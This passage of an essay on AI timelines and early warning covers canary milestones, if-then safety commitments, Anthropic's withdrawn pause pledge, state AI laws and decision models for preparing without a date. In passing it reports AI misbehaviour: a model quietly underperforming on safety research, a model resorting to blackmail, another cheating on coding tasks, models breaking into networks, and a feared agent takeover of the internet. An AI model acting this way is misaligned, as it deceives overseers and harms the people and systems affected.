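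Etzioni has changed his mind about AI's generality, but apparently not about whether it is an independent threat. Early in 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents were "power tools, but still tools", and that they were not yet reliable. In August he agreed with Gates, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (Etzioni, 2026), that AI was displacing young workers first, the sort of problem Etzioni had wanted people to concentrate on in 2020. In his column *Murphy's Law of AI*, he called that summer's break-ins entirely predictable and argued that better alignment would not prevent the next one and that developers should restrict what an agent can access. He is now asking for red lines of a kind, but because software goes wrong, not because a warning sign has appeared.

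### Drawing the map first

Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a more systematic method with three steps.

Researchers begin by asking experts for milestones on the way to some event. For AGI, they should ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, instead of asking them what AGI requires, since nobody is an expert on that. They should also ask psychologists which human abilities machines seem to lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone.

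The experts next draw a map of how the milestones depend on one another. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. They argue about the arrows and vote if they can't agree.

Finally, they identify the canaries by looking for milestones with many arrows leading out of them and for bottlenecks that all later milestones depend on. When AI reaches a canary, several other advances become more likely at once, so it should give earlier warning than a milestone near the end of the map.

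Cremer and Whittlestone tried this out on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what was holding machine learning back. The two of them turned the answers into milestones and drew the arrows themselves. One chain on the map runs from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for things that can't be observed, to reasoning about causes. They found three candidate canaries:

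- Abstract, separable representations of the input, which they thought underpinned grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, which would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations.
- The ability to use concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

This list is better than Etzioni's because it links each canary to what it is supposed to warn of. Someone who disagrees can point to the arrow they think is wrong. But the list is no easier to interpret. AI's grammar is now excellent, and its mathematics is better than that of most mathematicians. If the map is right, AI must have acquired the representations that these abilities depend on, and the first warning sign has appeared. But AI may have gained the abilities some other way, in which case the arrow was wrong. There is no agreed test for the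 representations themselves, so the results in mathematics can't show which explanation is correct.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge most of the difficulties. They call their map far from definitive, since the method is meant for a large and varied group of experts. They warn that a good map of what AI still needs could also help people build it. They would rather set the bar for a canary too low than miss something, and they accept that this will cause some false alarms. They also say that the method assumes a time lag between a canary and what follows, but that progress could be very rapid in some cases. They suggest that future maps include estimates of time, which is what Yudkowsky said was missing.

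Their canaries are also meant to start a public discussion among citizens and experts about how to respond to a coming technology. That is a sensible use of early warning, but a discussion can end without anyone acting.

### If this, then that

A different approach is to decide beforehand how to respond. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay releasing or developing the model for as long as it takes to provide them. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would have to be able to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model.

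People with very different timelines can agree in advance to respond if AI gains a particular dangerous ability. Someone who expects that ability in fifty years gives up nothing by making the promise. The commitment requires only a test for that one danger, not a sign that AGI is near. If Grace is right that people can build alarms for AI as they build fire alarms, a commitment like this would be a way to build one.

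Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The company promised to test its models again after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, so that none could far exceed a threshold between tests, and to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

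Some of these alarms have since gone off. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons, so it tightened its security and added filters before release, as it had promised. The if-then commitment worked as intended, although the model may not have posed the danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of that period did not significantly change whether they completed the core tasks. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and Anthropic had said only that it couldn't exclude the risk. But finding out whether a model has crossed even a fairly precise line is expensive, and these results came nine months after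 the release.

The case of OpenAI is more worrying. It rates its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. The UK AI Security Institute said on 1 December 2026 that its own tests supported the rating. Both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it would halt development of a model at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards. Both models are now on sale, so OpenAI evidently thinks its safeguards are good enough, but the company set the threshold, ran the tests, and decided what would satisfy its own promise.

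### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

In February 2026 Anthropic announced a new version of its policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It said the thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected, and its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections the old policy required for very capable models. Finally, it argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead.

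Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders may learn more from these than they did from the old policy. The argument about competitors is also serious, and Stanciuc gave it as the reason Anthropic's worried staff kept building. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models approached the levels at which it might have had to stop. Yudkowsky's donors had behaved in much the same way when they planned to give the next year and then put it off again.

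Bill Gates said in August that the industry was crossing safety lines it had once promised to respect (Bishop, *'I am very concerned'*, 2026). On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). Dario Amodei has meanwhile become more worried. In September he said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). He wanted the industry to slow down together. This is consistent with the February decision, but it makes Anthropic's response depend on companies that have made no such promise.

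### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold and what they do if it has. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

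New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Both laws make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own warning signs, but neither specifies an ability at which a company has to stop. A developer that wants to avoid pausing can write a framework that never requires a pause, or change a stricter one it has already written and explain why.

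### Which part is missing?

There is still no measurable sign that could serve as an alarm for AGI itself. People disagree about what AGI is, and Etzioni's canaries show that they would also disagree about its precursors. Narrower dangers are easier to measure. A laboratory can test in a few days whether a model can break into a hardened network without help, at $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Such tests can still fail. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and a model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities could score below a threshold that its abilities exceed. Tests may also give very little notice. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the UK institute's hardest network, and its successor did so every time. Companies can gain some lead time by setting thresholds low, as Cremer and Whittlestone recommend. Lower thresholds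 cause more false alarms, though, and a company that bears the burden of each one will be tempted to raise the threshold.

For these narrower dangers, the most serious gap is that nobody has to respond to a warning sign. Anthropic chose a sign and promised a response, then withdrew the promise. When OpenAI's highest alarm went off, OpenAI itself decided what that meant. More accurate tests would not have changed either outcome, but a regulator with the power to block a model might have. This gap is also the easiest of the three to close, because a legislature can require a response, while it can't produce a definition of AGI that everyone accepts or an extra five years. The bills before Congress would give the government the power to block a model.

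There is more agreement about this than about the danger itself. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) describes an October debate between Etzioni and Tegmark, a physicist who has warned about superintelligence for years. They could not agree on whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error, but they agreed that corporate self-regulation won't work.

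## When does an unknown date justify acting now?

One reader replied to Yudkowsky's essay with the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it lands on 1, which takes twenty rolls on average. If the first hundred rolls all miss, the expected wait is still twenty more rolls, and it is still twenty just before the roll that lands on 1. The person rolling knows in advance that their estimate will be far too long at that moment, but they can't improve it, and they have made no mistake.

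If they roll once a year, the hazard rate is 5%, meaning a 5% chance that the event happens in the coming year if it has not happened yet. The chance of ten misses in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of a 1 within ten years. No warning comes before a 1, but anyone who knows the odds can still decide whether to prepare.

Nobody knows the hazard rate for AGI, and it may change from year to year. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026 by the nonprofit research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive within five years. That works out at about 4.4% a year, close to the rate for the die. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned. He gives even odds that it will arrive by 2038, and an 80% chance that the wait will be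 between 3 and 100 years. He expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI is imminent, when only crude responses will be possible.

### The cost of waiting

A simple model shows when it makes sense to prepare without a date. Suppose that preparing costs C and averts a loss of D. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives within some period, such as ten years, and let q be the chance that, if it does, an alarm comes early enough for people to prepare. Acting now costs C whatever happens. People who wait pay nothing if AGI does not arrive. If it does arrive, they pay C when the alarm comes in time and lose D when it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is therefore:

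p[qC + (1 − q)D]

The table gives this cost for a loss a hundred times as large as the cost of preparing (D = 100C).

| Chance of AGI (p) | Chance of a timely alarm (q) | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10C | Act now |
| 10% | 50% | 5.05C | Act now |
| 10% | 99% | 0.2C | Wait |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.1C | Wait |

In the last row no alarm will ever come, yet waiting still has the lower expected loss because AGI is so unlikely to arrive in the period. The absence of an alarm therefore does not by itself justify acting now. If no alarm will come, acting now is justified only when p is greater than C/D, which is 1% here.

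The case for waiting is weaker in the second row, where AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. Waiting has the lower expected loss only if q, the chance of a timely alarm, is above 91%, so an even chance is far too low. Acting now can therefore have the lower expected loss even if Yudkowsky's forecast is wrong.

A value as high as 91% is hard to defend, because it requires that a sign appear, that people accept it, and that enough time remain. If each of these has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, q is only 51%. Events since 2017 do not suggest better odds, because even the resignation of September 2026 led to no agreed response.

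But q depends on who is waiting and what they plan to do. A government may need broad agreement before it can act, while a researcher can respond to signs that other people still dispute. Grace's criticism of the essay matters most here, because someone who watches the evidence and trusts their own judgement has a higher q than a society that needs an alarm. Lead time also varies with the task. A few months might be enough to restrict access to a dangerous model, but not to train a generation of researchers.

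### False alarms and weak protection

The model leaves out false alarms. If an alarm goes off when AGI is not coming, people who waited for it incur the cost C unnecessarily. If p is 10% and there is a 50% chance of a false alarm when AGI does not arrive, this adds 0.45C to the expected cost of waiting, which would not change which choice has the lower expected cost in any row of the table. False alarms do more harm by making people more likely to ignore the next one, which lowers q.

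The model also assumes that preparation prevents the entire loss. If preparation prevents only a share of the loss, and no alarm is coming, acting now is worthwhile when that share multiplied by pD is greater than C. With a 10% chance of AGI and D = 100C, preparation has to prevent more than a tenth of the loss. If it prevents only a twentieth, people spend C to reduce the expected loss by 0.5C.

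Andrew Ng complained that he did not know how to work productively on the problem, which implies that this share is close to zero. If he was right, no argument about alarms or timelines could have justified the work.

A third omission is that people who wait may learn which precautions work, or that they don't need any. Economists have studied the value of such learning since the 1970s.

### Keeping options open

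In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that uncertainty can be a reason to delay an irreversible decision. In the standard example, a landowner can develop a piece of land now, develop it later or preserve it. Development is permanent, and the owner will know more about the land's value later.

Suppose developing a piece of land is worth 100, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 180 or nothing, with equal odds. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so an owner who has to choose now should develop. An owner who waits can preserve the land if it proves valuable and develop it if it doesn't, which is worth 140 on average (half of 180 plus half of 100). The extra 40 is the option value of waiting. In general, option value is the average result of choosing after learning, minus the best average result of choosing before. It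 can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore the new information and make the same choice. But waiting can also have costs, and here the owner should wait only if they are less than 40.

Pindyck (2001) explains in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* that there are two kinds of irreversibility and that "they work in opposite directions". Money that can't be recovered is a reason to wait, while damage that can't be undone is a reason to act. Nobody can recover money and careers spent on the wrong alignment research, which sounds like a reason to put that work off. But Arrow and Fisher's result favoured caution because they were worried about the second kind of irreversibility, the permanent loss of the land.

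Pindyck gives an example in which a policy to stop a pollutant costs $2 billion. The pollutant does $20 of harm per ton each year, and in ten years this will change to either $10 or $30, with equal odds. Waiting ten years to learn the true harm is better than adopting the policy now by $87 million, even though the policy's benefits are $2.5 billion by a conventional calculation. This assumes that the pollutant decays at 2% a year. If it decays at 1%, the damage lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million.

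Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this example. If the harm will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton, with the same average as before, waiting is better by $506 million. The higher possible harm doesn't affect the comparison, because the government would adopt the policy after ten years if the harm proved high. Waiting helps because it avoids a useless policy if the harm proves low.

That reasoning depends on the government getting the bad news while it can still act. With AGI, people might learn how bad the worst case is only by living through it. If so, its severity matters a great deal, and greater uncertainty is no longer a reason to wait.

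The option to postpone a decision is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime, as Fisher (1997) shows in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty cannot be resolved. Yudkowsky's claim that the timing will stay unclear therefore implies that waiting has little option value, at least for anyone hoping to learn the date.

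People can learn other things by waiting, though. Suppose a researcher can prepare for one of two equally likely kinds of AGI, and work on the wrong kind is useless. Choosing now gives a 50% chance of doing the right work. In five years the researcher will know which kind is coming and can do the right work quickly, as long as AGI has not already arrived. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, there is a 77% chance that it hasn't, so waiting is better. At 20% a year the chance is 33%, so choosing now is better. The two choices are equally good at about 13% a year.

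A real researcher has choices beyond these two, such as working on something useful for both kinds of AGI. The example also leaves out some of the harm that delay can do. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay often reduces an action's benefits gradually and sometimes means missing a key opportunity.

The same reasoning seems to favour delaying AGI, which may be as irreversible as developing the land, but delay causes irreversible losses too. Bostrom (2026) considers superintelligence from the standpoint of people who already exist, and compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that, from this standpoint, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A person who gives more weight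 to future generations would accept a longer delay. So even people who agree about p and q may disagree about a general slowdown, because they disagree about how much would be lost. Alignment research is easier to justify, because it does not require people to give up the benefits of AI for years.

### What to do first

In a July 2014 article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord set out which kinds of work benefit from starting early. His main reason for delay was that people predict the distant future poorly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that AI was not the biggest danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

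He gives four reasons to do some work early:

- Course setting: a movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes direction sooner.
- Self-improvement: skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research has to happen in stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

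Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew needed at most a couple of years' head start. He recommended spending the next decade mainly on the first three and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He still wanted some early research to find out whether the risks were real and to attract academics to the field.

This is a better case for "later" than the ones Yudkowsky attacked, because Ord specified what people should do in the meantime and roughly when they should switch. It also depended on a forecast, for which Ord cited a survey where experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and leading researchers gave even odds by 2050. His decade of preparation ended in 2024, so by his own schedule it is time for specific research.

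In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) try to calculate how quickly funders should spend. They imagine one funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have set aside for risks from AI. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) The funder can buy research into making AGI safe, or influence over the people who build it. Unspent money earns a return, while research and influence gradually become out of date.

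Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. More preparation raises the chance that AGI goes well, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model calculates this chance for every possible arrival date, weights each date by its probability, and looks for the spending plan with the best average. As a formula, it maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d is a discount for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. Cook and Corlouer set d at 2% a year. The funder never needs to know the date.

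They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, when actual spending was at most 3%. The highest rate applies if AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2030 and is hard to make safe. With even odds by 2040 and medium difficulty, the best rate is about 12%. It falls to roughly 5% or 6% if AGI is hard to make safe but probably distant, because the funder does better to save until there is enough money to make a real difference. In a later version, which drew most of the inputs at random to reflect uncertainty about them, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards.

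Cook and Corlouer also modeled a fire alarm that reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. The outcome improved by 36% if the alarm let the funder spend a tenth of the money in the last six months before AGI, and by 56% if it let the funder spend a fifth in the last year. Surprisingly, funders who can expect an alarm should spend more before it sounds than funders who can't.

Their assumptions about the last months suggest why. They expected that doubling late research money would produce less than 4% more progress, but they assumed that late work would achieve more if there was more earlier work to build on. An alarm that prompts late work therefore makes early preparation more valuable. This effect is absent from the simple cost model, in which people who hear the alarm in time can prepare just as well as people who started years before.

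The precise percentages deserve little trust. The model has about forty adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each of his estimates, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it mostly ignores research that other people pay for. They also assumed the movement's money would grow by 20% a year at first. Of the $32.3 billion they counted, $17 billion was the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX went bankrupt within three weeks of publication. Savings can disappear before anyone needs them, which is another reason not to save all the money for an alarm.

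In an alternative version of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest effort comes after the single most likely year for AGI. A reader asked in the forum discussion whether this result was absurd enough to count against the model. It is less strange than it sounds, because most of the probability can lie after the most likely year. Forecasts for AGI usually have a long tail. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, but Ord reports that it gives only a 27% chance of AGI by then.

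Funders should spend more slowly under other models. In an earlier one by Michael Dickens, from *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, they spend nothing on research while AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the decade, then about 3% of their capital a year as the median date approaches. These funders do wait, but they start spending in response to a change in probability, so they don't need public agreement.

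Dickens (2026) returned to the question in May, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, to plan his own donations. He wants to give away an equal amount every year until AI makes his money irrelevant, but he doesn't know how many years that will be. The die shows why no fixed plan avoids both running out of money too early and giving it away too slowly. Someone who expects to wait twenty years might give away a twentieth of their savings each year. At a hazard rate of 5%, there is a 36% chance that the money will run out before AGI arrives, and a good chance that AGI will arrive with much of it unspent.

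People with different resources may also need different plans. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It concludes that researchers who can start immediately probably do most to prevent an AI takeover by focusing on the early dates, when few other people will be ready. It also concludes that money does more if full automation takes closer to ten years, because organisations need time to grow before they can use tens of billions of dollars well. Forethought calls this a rough note and is not very confident in it. Unlike a single spending rate, though, this approach lets a researcher start today while a donor holds some money back.

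People disagree about how much donors should save for later. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested investing some money to pay later for AI systems that can fully replace human workers. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the charitable funding platform Manifund, objects that people should spend while humans still have some power in the world. It adds that donations now create more good projects to fund over the next few years. MacAskill's plan depends on a period when AI is capable enough to do the work and people can still control it. Donors who save everything for that period are assuming it will last long enough for them to use the money, much as people who wait for an alarm assume it will leave them enough time to act.

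### Is this Pascal's wager?

Etzioni compared preparing for an AI catastrophe to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The cost model can go wrong in the same way, because a large enough imagined loss would justify preparing for almost anything. If D is a trillion times C, for example, a chance of slightly more than one in a trillion is enough to justify acting.

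Some arguments for reducing extinction risk rely on enormous numbers. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) argues that the future is likely to contain a vast number of sentient beings, and that society can feasibly try to influence their lives. On that view, even a tiny reduction in risk can be worth a great deal. People can reject this reasoning and still accept that preparing for AGI makes sense.

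Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, as with the die. The median researcher in the survey Grace helped run gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If preparation would prevent only a tenth of those outcomes, it has a 0.2% chance, or one in 500, of averting a disaster (0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1). Spending $10 billion on it would be worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than $5 trillion, which is less than a twentieth of what the world produces in a year. Extinction would cost far more than that, even without counting the people who might have lived later.

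All three probabilities are open to dispute. Someone who shares Etzioni's 2020 view that AGI may be centuries away could put the chance of AGI within the decade at 0.1%, which lowers the chance of averting a disaster to one in 200,000. Preparation would then be much harder to justify without appealing to enormous losses. Etzioni's comparison is therefore fair if AGI is as unlikely as he thought, but it gives no independent reason to think so.

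Another weakness of Pascal's wager is that a different god might punish the believer. Likewise, some work meant to make AI safer could make it more dangerous. Cook and Corlouer mention that heavy spending on AI risk might draw attention to AI and speed up investment in it. If the chance of doing good were one in a trillion, nobody could tell whether harm was more likely than benefit, but when it is one in 500, people can examine a particular project and make a reasonable judgement.

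The chance that any one person prevents a disaster is still tiny. If ten thousand people share the work in the example equally, each has about a one-in-five-million chance of doing so, but each also does only a ten-thousandth of the work. People accept similar odds when they vote or get vaccinated. The ten-thousandth person may well achieve less than the first, so the argument doesn't show that everyone should join in.

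### Earthquakes and doctorates

Engineers already take expensive precautions against disasters that have no date. Nobody can say when the next large earthquake will strike a city, but seismologists can estimate how often strong shaking occurs there. Many building codes require ordinary buildings to withstand a level of shaking that has only a 10% chance of being exceeded in fifty years. That is a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year, less than a twentieth of the die's. Early-warning systems can give people a few seconds' notice, which is enough time to stop a train, but buildings have to be strengthened in advance.

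Seismologists can estimate how often earthquakes occur from a long record of them, and engineers have seen which buildings survive. Neither kind of evidence exists for AGI. Cities have also tended to tighten their building codes after a disaster. California, for example, passed a law requiring safer school buildings a month after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933. Learning this way depends on surviving the first disaster, and people who fear extinction from AI doubt that humanity would.

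Still, earthquakes show that an unknown date is no reason to carry on as usual. Ord makes the same point with the example of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't ignore the volcano just because experts also think it may stay quiet. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says a common mistake is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on.

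The opposite mistake is to plan as if AGI were certain to arrive soon. A student who wants to work on alignment might wonder whether there is still time for a five-year doctorate. Their chance of finishing before AGI arrives is 77% at a hazard rate of 5% a year and 33% at a rate of 20%.

Whether the doctorate is worth it depends on what else the student could do. Suppose they could start useful work today, would do nothing useful during the doctorate, and face a constant hazard rate. At 5% a year, the doctorate has to make their later work about 1.3 times as valuable to be worth the delay. At 20% a year, the work has to be about three times as valuable. Many doctorates could meet the first requirement, but far fewer could meet the second. Both requirements are lower if the research is useful in itself, and higher if the field needs people more urgently now than it will in five years.

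Ord faced a similar choice about whether to write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five, which reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI.

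The student can also reconsider later. If they begin the doctorate believing the hazard rate is 5% and decide after three years that it is 20%, they still have a 64% chance of finishing the last two years in time. Finishing is then worthwhile if it makes their later work at least about 1.6 times as valuable as it would be if they left at once. They might therefore reasonably finish the degree even if they would not start one at a 20% rate.

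## Can a warning without a date be tested?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. "AGI could arrive at any time" is not falsifiable, because the claim is right if AGI arrives tomorrow, and if fifty years pass without it, AGI could still arrive later. Yudkowsky admired past forecasters who said all along that an invention might come tomorrow or in several decades, but hardly any arrival date could have proved them wrong.

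The claim that AGI could arrive at any time is unfalsifiable and probably true, but it is too weak to justify doing anything. A large asteroid could also strike at any time, and people spend little on preparing for one because the chance in any one year is tiny. Anyone who calls preparing for AGI urgent is therefore relying on an estimate of how likely it is to arrive soon, even if they never state it.

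A person who names a single date runs a much greater risk of being proved wrong. If they say 2027, the end of that year will show whether they were right, provided people agree on what AGI is. But few forecasters believe in one date, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* Ord counts quoting such estimates without their error bars as a common mistake. A probability for each year describes a forecaster's uncertainty more honestly and can still be scored, but for a very long time the score is only weak evidence of how good the forecast is.

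### Nine years without AGI

Suppose three people had each given a constant hazard rate for AGI when the essay came out in 2017. A standard way to score them is by the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| Hazard rate | Chance of no AGI in nine years | Chance of AGI within nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 96% | 4% |
| 5% a year | 63% | 37% |
| 50% a year | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If AGI has not arrived, the person who said 50% was almost certainly wrong, but the other two forecasts are still hard to tell apart. AGI's absence was about one and a half times as likely under the 0.5% forecast as under the 5% forecast, so someone who began by finding the two equally plausible should now put about 60% on the lower one. At that rate, it would take about 65 years without AGI for the odds to reach twenty to one in favor of the lower forecast.

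The arrival of AGI would be much more informative. An arrival next year would be ten times as likely under the 5% forecast as under the 0.5% forecast. If it happened, the odds would be between six and seven to one in favour of the 5% forecast, even after the nine quiet years. But people deciding whether to prepare need to know which forecast is better before AGI arrives.

The score also depends on how AGI is defined, so two people who agree on every fact about the past nine years can disagree about which forecaster did better. If AGI existed by 2025, as Tyler Cowen believes, the right-hand column of the table applies, and the 5% forecast beats the 0.5% forecast by about eight to one.

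Anyone can check a weather forecaster's calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, by comparing hundreds of forecasts with the weather that followed. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its arrival can't be checked this way. The only way to check an AGI forecaster's calibration beforehand is to test other predictions that follow from their view, preferably about the next year. Critics of MIRI complain that it has declined to make such predictions.

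### The charge of unfalsifiability

In a 2024 response to MIRI's new communications strategy, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers "rarely provide any novel predictions about what will happen before AI doom". He understood that several people at MIRI put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80% unless the world paused development, while his own figure was below 20%. He argued that if their model of the world could support such a sweeping and confident claim, it should also produce predictions that other people could check beforehand.

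Barnett accepts the milder claims that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He was asking for evidence in proportion to the confidence of the stronger claims. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same demand when he asked a panel of experts what AI would be unable to do in two years.

The following year Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, published a longer attack. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book's central claim, as Barnett and his colleagues summarise it, is that AI trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They accept that nobody could be expected to produce a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But they argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable"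 if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about earlier systems.

They illustrate this with a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be being kind or might be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody would take the plot seriously without specific evidence. They think Yudkowsky and Soares reason like someone who suspects poison anyway when they dismiss a chatbot's friendliness as something its training would produce whatever its real goals were.

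Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, another Claude model regularly cheating on coding tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots driving users into delusion. They say the "alien drives" theory predicts such behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that every example is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, and that the behaviour is rare.

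That answer is open to the same objection. If blackmail and cheating both count as human, it is hard to think of any bad behaviour, short of the truly bizarre, that would count against the "human drives" theory. The events of 2026 have not settled the matter either. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research, but people on each side could fit this behaviour into what they already believed. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares bear more of the burden of proof, because they make the more confident claim. According to Bensinger and colleagues, MIRI's research leadership put the chance of extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response.

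### What applies to timing

The Mechanize essay argues against claims about what AI will want. It does not discuss when AGI will arrive or whether an alarm will precede it, so a reader could accept all of it and still think AGI is two years away. Its writers make their living from the prospect of automating work, so they are unlikely to think AI will stop improving.

One part of their criticism does apply to timing. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of saying after each new development that their theory had allowed for it all along. The 2017 essay makes this possible, because its points about doubting experts and ambiguous milestones fit a decade of rapid progress and a decade of stagnation equally well.

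But evidence can count against Yudkowsky's views. Readers who joined the argument over MIRI pointed out that he had once expected a small group to write a program that would improve itself into AGI, had mocked the neural networks that now dominate the field, and had played down the importance of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo thought some of this uncharitable, because better algorithms account for roughly half of recent progress. If the readers are broadly right, Yudkowsky did make predictions about the path to AGI and several failed, so the complaint should be that these failures did so little to reduce his confidence about the outcome.

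Evidence can make anyone more confident only if the opposite evidence would have made them less confident. Someone who began to expect AGI sooner when ChatGPT appeared should therefore expect it later after a year of disappointing models. A forecaster whose estimates only ever move in one direction either has seen an unlikely run of evidence or is not following the evidence.

### Endpoints and paths

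Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. MIRI's usual example is a game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. A human player can't predict Stockfish's next move, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but the player can be nearly certain of losing.

The principle is sound, and physics has many examples of it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Barnett called the reply a cop-out because it reverses the usual pattern in forecasting without giving a good reason. He accepted cases in which the reason is known. People can be sure about the atom because physicists have measured enormous numbers of atoms, and about Stockfish because it has beaten so many players. He said he had not yet seen an argument that the outcome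 for AGI would be much the same however the technology developed.

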